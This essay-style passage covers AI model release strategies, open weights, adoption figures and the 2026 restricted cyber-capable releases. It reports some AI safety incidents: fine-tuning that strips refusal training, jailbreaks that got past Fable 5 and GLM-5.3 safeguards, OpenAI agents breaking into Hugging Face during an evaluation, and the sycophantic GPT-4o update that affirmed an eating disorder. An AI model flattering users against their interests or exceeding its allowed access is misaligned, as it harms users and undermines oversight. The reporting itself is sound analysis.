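When OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, it did not publish the weights. Customers instead sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply. The company could see how customers used the model, close their accounts, and change or withdraw the model.

In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, called this approach "structured access". The developer has to control both how people use a system and whether they can copy or alter it, because a user with a copy can remove any limits on its use. In 2021, for example, OpenAI found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, were producing sexual stories about children. The game's maker added a filter at OpenAI's request, but it also blocked harmless text, and players objected to staff reading their private stories.

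This kind of control is imperfect. Users find wordings that get past safeguards, competitors can train cheaper models on the model's answers, and someone could steal the weights. Outside researchers also depend on the company's goodwill for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering finding.

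Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later set out a scale of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023):

| Degree of release | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most a description | DeepMind's Gopher when it was announced |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | The image generator Midjourney |
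| Cloud-based | A connection for their own software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's Llama 2 |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | BLOOM, from an international research project |

A developer can move down this table at any time, but cannot move back up once the weights are public. It also may not control when they become public. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

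### What changes when the weights are public

A model has open weights when its developer publishes them so that anyone can run and alter the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the developer can then no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard in every copy or withdraw the model. Waymo could send new software to its whole fleet, but the developer of an open model has no such connection to the copies.

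In 2023 Meta lost control of who could use LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It announced the models in late February and sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. In March, Stanford researchers showed how to turn the smallest version into a chatbot for less than $600. They soon took down their public demonstration, partly because of its unsafe answers, but anyone with the weights could still use the same method.

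Safeguards inside a model offer little protection against someone who has its weights. A developer usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusal, which adjusts the weights. Anyone with the weights can then retrain the model on examples of compliance. After Meta openly released Llama 2 in July 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one version for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

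It is hard to find serious harm traceable to the LLaMA leak, despite early warnings of a flood of spam and fraud. The models of 2023 may have been too weak to do much damage. But Meta could not have stopped people from using the leaked models if the warnings had proved correct, and van de Poel's conditions for a fair experiment include the ability to stop the experiment.

The Chinese developer Z.ai faced the same problem with a more capable model in August 2026. According to Axios (2026), it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners had access during that time. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

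In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers of closed models keep the weights private, and the best closed models have stayed ahead of the best open ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting how many days before the release of an open model's weights a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

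Other estimates come from AISI, from *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI, and from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI.

| Date of estimate | Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
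| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. CAISI judged it similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. The measured lag evidently depends as much on the choice of tests as on the subject.

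The true lag could be longer than most of these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months where the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months where they were private. One likely reason is that developers train on public questions or on material close to them. However, AISI said it had probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had made no special effort to get their best performance.

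### What the lag means for withholding

Suppose a developer gives a new model only to trusted defenders, who need P months to prepare for wider use of its abilities. If an open model catches up after L months, the defenders have L − P months to spare. Say they need two months to find the flaws in important software, one to write the repairs, and three to get hospitals and utilities to install them, so P is 6. They finish a month early if the open model takes seven months to catch up, but if it takes four, attackers have two months to exploit unrepaired systems.

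In a recent example, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's skill at attacking software, and GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months later. Anthropic's researchers describe the two models as having similar abilities, though Epoch AI's longer estimate suggests the match may not be exact.

Security fixes can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to find flaws faster and also shorten the time between writing a fix and installing it.

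Withholding a model works best when there is a specific task to finish before others gain the same ability. It does much less against convincing fake news, because no fix will make readers immune to it. The lag between closed and open models may also change. AISI cautioned that its estimate of the lag did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

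People often can't run a large open model privately as soon as it is released. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so most users would have to rent servers, and the company that owns the servers might notice misuse. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the abilities of frontier models within a year. A government that relied on server companies to watch for misuse would have at most about a year before people could avoid that monitoring by running equally capable models at home.

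### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires access to the weights. OpenAI's partners had to negotiate a legal agreement before they got access to GPT-2. A developer can also refuse access for a study it dislikes. Published weights also let independent researchers repeat each other's tests on exactly the same model, which is difficult when a company keeps changing an online service.

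Openness also increases competition. Mozilla found that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index and cost 60 percent as much. Users of open models can keep confidential data on their own machines, and no supplier can withdraw a model they depend on. Mozilla's examples include an app that East African farmers can use without a phone signal to diagnose cassava disease, and speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Many of these benefits come from small or specialised models, so these benefits alone do not justify publishing the weights of the most capable models.

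The argument from defence does apply to capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can help prevent millions more. A closed developer could instead have given approved defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for it.

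Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI called Delangue's argument overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he pointed out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. The Hugging Face case does not resolve his objection, because a technology company with its own AI specialists is far better placed than a hospital to defend itself with an open model.

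Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that governments can no longer confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. Calling the debate moot goes too far if a delay of a few months lets defenders repair important software, but Uren's point is a fair objection to any plan to keep a capability secret indefinitely.

Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban would probably have done little to lengthen the lag between closed and open models, because the leading open model was Chinese. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than the Chinese model.

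## ChatGPT from research preview to mass use

Keeping a model's weights private does little to slow its spread if the developer lets anyone use it through a website. OpenAI released ChatGPT this way on 30 November 2022, as a free "research preview". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

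OpenAI (2022) reported that it had adapted ChatGPT from a model that finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then adjusted ChatGPT to write replies with higher scores. Software developers had been able to pay for similar models for months, but ChatGPT was free and had a simple chat window.

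Its users already had phones, browsers and internet connections, and OpenAI ran the model in Microsoft's existing data centres. Computing power was still a limit, and in early 2023 the site often turned people away because it was full. But OpenAI could relieve the shortage by renting more machines, and the number of users kept growing:

| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million | People who had signed up within five days |
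| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly users, in an estimate by the bank UBS |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly users |
| April 2025 | 500 million | Weekly users |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Weekly users |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI's weekly users in total |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The two entries of 100 million still show growth during 2023, because the first counts monthly users and the second counts weekly users, and more people use a service in a month than in a week. Someone who asks one question a week counts the same in these figures as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

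### How surveys measure adoption

Company figures cannot show what share of a population uses AI. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed more than 10,000 Americans in August and November 2024 for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They found that nearly 40 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

They compared generative AI with older technologies by counting from each one's first mass-market product. Generative AI reached nearly 40 percent adoption two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet reached about 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and the personal computer reached a similar level three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981. At work, however, generative AI spread only about as fast as the PC.

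The comparison depends on the starting date, and both technologies look slower if the count begins earlier. Hobbyists bought personal computers in the 1970s, and OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 from 2020. Price also matters. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, while a person who already owned a computer could try ChatGPT for free. Generative AI therefore spread quickly partly because people already had computers and the internet, which had taken decades to reach most homes.

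Later surveys give very different figures, mainly because they count different things:

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who use generative AI at all | 62% | May 2026 |
| Americans who use it every day | About 15% | May 2026 |
| American workers who use it for their jobs | About 41% | November 2025 |
| American firms that use AI | About 18% | End of 2025 |

The first figure comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which also reports that only a quarter of users use these tools daily. The second figure is a quarter of 62 percent. The figures for workers and firms come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

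The share of firms using AI is low partly because a shop with three employees counts as much as a company with 100,000. Employees may also use a chatbot without telling their employer. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", which might leave out a firm that used it only for marketing. In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

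The Stanford lab notes that one series of worker surveys shows use at work falling, while two others show it rising towards half of all workers. Overall use has kept growing. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that it had risen by ten percentage points in a year, to 54.6 percent of adults under 65.

### Learning from public use

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing systems and improving them in use "iterative deployment". It presented ChatGPT as the latest step in this practice, and said that some of the chatbot's safeguards drew on experience with GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. The company hoped users would report problems it did not yet know about, particularly harmful replies in ordinary use, and offered them the chance to win up to $500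 in credits.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman made the broader argument that a series of releases would give people, governments and institutions time to see what AI could do, adapt to it and write rules. If developers instead worked in secret and then released a far more powerful system, society would have to do all of this at once. Developers would also learn from each release how people used and misused their products. Collingridge had similarly favoured small steps that people could correct.

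OpenAI released successive models in steps, but it did not limit how many people could use each one. It had released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, whereas anyone in a supported country could sign up for ChatGPT on the first day. Each later change could affect a large number of people before anyone had seen its effects on a small group.

A public release also puts pressure on competitors. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Anthropic's model and what the public could use. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine a month earlier. In long conversations, the chatbot insulted users and declared its love for a reporter, and Microsoft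 soon limited each conversation to five exchanges. Microsoft learned from real use, as OpenAI argues companies do, but a few patient testers could probably have found the same fault.

Critics of iterative deployment object that users never consented to an experiment. OpenAI can reply that people chose to sign up, saw warnings and could stop using ChatGPT. That reply is fair for the first users, who came out of curiosity, but weaker for people who later came to rely on the product. It does not cover people who never signed up, such as teachers whose students handed in essays it had written.

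Van de Poel proposed addressing the consent problem through approval by a democratically legitimate body, but no such body approved ChatGPT. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The authority had power over the company, but first used it when ChatGPT already had a mass audience.

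### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, severely tested OpenAI's approach. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update in detail. The company's engineers usually test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate the result. This update was meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Among other changes, engineers added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

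People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so this reward probably encouraged agreement. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the influence of a stronger reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

The company checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
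| Automated tests | Mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | How a small group of users rated and used the new version | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing | How the model behaved in conversation with experienced staff | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

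None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's interests. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some of the hands-on testers worried about the model's changed tone, though none named sycophancy. Managers weighed these concerns against good test results and released the model.

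The updated model praised users extravagantly. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one person complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. It could also encourage dangerous behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

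OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it ran every copy of the model itself. Meta could not have withdrawn the leaked LLaMA weights in the same way.

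OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin", but he welcomed OpenAI's second explanation as similar to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025).

In the second account, OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each release;
- treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when the measurements look good;
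- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The last promise partly addresses the consent objection. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A user in the same forum thread asked for a list of changes and a way to defer or decline them. OpenAI promised more information and a choice of personalities, but not a right to refuse updates. Keeping every old version running would be expensive and would leave some users with faults OpenAI had already fixed.

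### What the tests missed

The A/B test failed because it measured much the same thing as the faulty reward. Engineers trained the model partly on users' ratings and then checked it partly by asking whether users liked it. A model that flatters people tends to do well on both. Serious faults in driverless cars are too rare to appear in a short test, but OpenAI's testers probably encountered the flattery often. Testing ten times as many users would have produced the same misleading result with more precision.

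A short test also cannot show how a relationship with a chatbot develops. Months of agreement could strengthen a delusion, even though a compliment on the first day may be harmless. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Testing can also miss uses that people find only after a product's release. OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

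At this scale, even a rare vulnerability affects many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share was the same in April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, about 350,000 of them showed such signs in a typical week. Nobody knows how many of them the update harmed. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would probably have included one such person or none.

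OpenAI could undo the update quickly because people hadn't had time to get used to it. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, and many users protested that they had lost something close to a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Only 15 months after its release, GPT-4o had become hard to withdraw, as in the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

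Some of these failures were avoidable. Questions designed to tempt the model into agreeing with false or dangerous statements could have exposed the problem, and researchers had published such tests before 2025. The hands-on testers had also noticed something that did not show up in the measurements. OpenAI's experience is at least as strong an argument for broader testing and a slower rollout as it is for learning from the public.

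### The case that the gap is still wide

A product can reach a billion people without changing much of what they do. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

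They separate four stages:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns methods into applications, meaning products that people can use.
- Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion, the wider spread of use, may require new laws and social norms, or firms with a different structure.

Each stage has its own limits. A method may improve quickly, but an application has to work reliably in messy conditions, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down for a model to learn. People then have to change their habits. On this view, ChatGPT's launch shortened only the step between having a model and offering it to the public.

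Electricity is their main historical example. Factories gained little when owners installed electric motors but kept the old layout. The large gains came when owners rearranged buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Almost 40 years passed between Edison's first power station and a clear effect on productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are costly. They had examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had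 already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

The sepsis tool supports their point about reliability better than their point about speed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017 and that it did not need FDA review. The tool had spread widely before independent researchers showed how poorly it worked.

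Narayanan and Kapoor also question the comparison with the personal computer. Generative AI was widely used in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American work hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. If AI makes people 25 percent more productive during those hours, total productivity rises by about 0.1 to 0.9 percent.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that "deployment is not diffusion". They note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. But such a gap can narrow quickly. GPT-5 selected the reasoning mode automatically, and use rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

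### Depth of use in 2026

The best recent evidence on work gives their view considerable support. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on four surveys answered by nearly 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, marked the ones that were part of their job, and said which of those they regularly used generative AI for.

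The economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but use exceeded 70 percent in only one occupation in six. It did not exceed 70 percent for any single task. Use was highest in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and in tasks involving manual work or direct contact with people. The economists suggest that responsibility for someone's care or safety, and fear of liability, may explain some of the low figures.

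Office and administrative workers used AI less than studies of its abilities had predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. People with more freedom in how they worked used it more. This fits the argument that the pace of adoption depends on organisations as well as the technology.

The same study found reasons to expect faster change. Experienced users applied AI to more tasks, and people who used it in one part of their lives tended to start using it in others. Once someone has learned to use a chatbot, each further use takes little effort. However, the survey cannot show how much of a task the AI did, so a worker who asks for a better opening sentence counts the same as one who hands over the whole report.

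The picture in medicine is similarly mixed. City Journal reports that the FDA has approved more than 1,200 AI applications, up from about 40 a decade ago, mostly to help doctors read scans. Hospitals also use many AI tools that don't need FDA approval. *The deployment has already happened*, citing Becker's Hospital Review, reports that CommonSpirit Health had about 250 AI tools in more than 150 hospitals in 2026, and that Kaiser Permanente used AI to write consultation notes in 40 hospitals. These figures show that hospitals are quickly adopting AI for supporting tasks, but not that they let it treat patients without a doctor.

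Reliability remains an obstacle to handing over such decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a 2026 paper on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they recommend measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten may be very useful to a programmer who checks its work but unacceptable to a hospital that has no way to check it.

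### Critics and the authors' replies

The most detailed criticism comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid rise of superhuman AI, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a prediction tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

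Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider second opinions a sensible use, since even an unreliable system can catch errors. They add that doctors are still subject to malpractice claims and professional rules.

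Their reply answers the claim that doctors are giving up their judgment. It is less convincing against the claim that use can bypass institutions, because a hospital cannot test or monitor a tool if it does not know its doctors are using it.

The AI Futures Project also thinks hours of use are a poor measure of importance, because a government official could get a disastrous policy from a chatbot in one session. It expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and points out that AI companies are lightly regulated and already skilled at using their own models. If those models speed up AI research enough, slow adoption elsewhere might make little difference.

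Narayanan and Kapoor respond that limits outside the laboratory would remain. People would still have to come to trust a better model, it would have to fit into existing institutions, and drug testing and social experiments would still take time. They accept that they are most likely to be wrong on this point. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

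The two groups agreed on more than expected in a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both consider AI a normal technology until it reaches strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), their term for AI that can do virtually everything that top human experts can. They agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also think it possible that AI will still be too unreliable in 2029 for settings that demand very high assurance.

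One of their shared forecasts has already failed. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem open since 1991. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view, which always allowed for rapid progress in methods. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they have founded a research organisation to study what slows that change.

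Capability results cannot easily refute the view that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies, so the best test is how deeply people use AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) sees nothing unusual so far in how people are adopting generative AI and calls it boring. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start would not prove the view. The objection is logically sound, but several more years of shallow use would make a sudden transformation less plausible.

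Regulators can therefore expect more time for some problems than for others. A hospital will need years to reorganise its wards around AI, which gives officials time to examine the changes, whereas a chatbot can encourage someone's delusion in one conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor list sycophancy among the effects that surprised most observers. They favour resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over trying to predict every harm.

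They also argue that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment rather than development. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before adoption was an issue, so that claim needs at least an exception.

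## The restricted model releases of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each finished a powerful model but gave it only to selected users, as OpenAI had done with the larger versions of GPT-2. This time the main worry was hacking, because the new models were very good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them.

### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it to the public. It had built the model for general use, but a model that can write complex software can also attack it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in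 the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and developed many working attacks.

Anthropic chose who could use the model. Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, began with 11 outside partners. They were Apple, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens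 (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the first day. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic investigated whether they had got in through one of its suppliers. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks. Selecting users carefully gives little protection if a supplier's systems are less secure than the developer's.

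### What the partners found

About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

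Fixes were much slower, especially in open-source software. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. For most of the flaws it found, someone at Anthropic or an outside security firm had to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it was, check that no fix existed and write a report. The software's maintainers, often volunteers, then had to write and publish a fix. They had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

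Companies could fix vulnerabilities faster in code they owned. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release. Anthropic released a public version one week later.

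### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on the same day that Anthropic expanded its programme. The order invites developers to give the federal government access to a new model for up to 30 days before a wider release. The White House first proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump called off a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text. PBS quotes him as saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

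The review applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. The law firm Steptoe expected it to cover highly capable general-purpose models with advanced cyber skills, but not routine business software. The order also encourages developers to give "trusted partners" outside government early access to find and fix vulnerabilities.

Several agencies share the work. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology among the agencies that had 60 days to act. The plan includes classified tests of what models can do. In practice, CAISI tested the models in the two disputes that followed. By May it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That month it signed testing agreements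 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026), and it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024.

The order gives officials no power to block a release. It includes an express statement that it is not intended to create mandatory licences or permits (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so a developer may decline the review or release the model after a bad result. The government has other legal powers, and it used one ten days later.

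The administration finalised its framework for these reviews in August but does not appear to have published it. Without a public text, outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers, what test results would lead officials to ask for a delay, or how a company could challenge such a request.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before its release.

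On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both versions off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter it received gave no specific details of the government's concern.

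The concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the order denied attackers little that they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could check its findings.

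Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

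The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others can find or obtain it.

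Amazon's discovery would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right. Such a scale would give officials a reason to ignore minor findings, but the companies drafting it would also benefit if it were lenient.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

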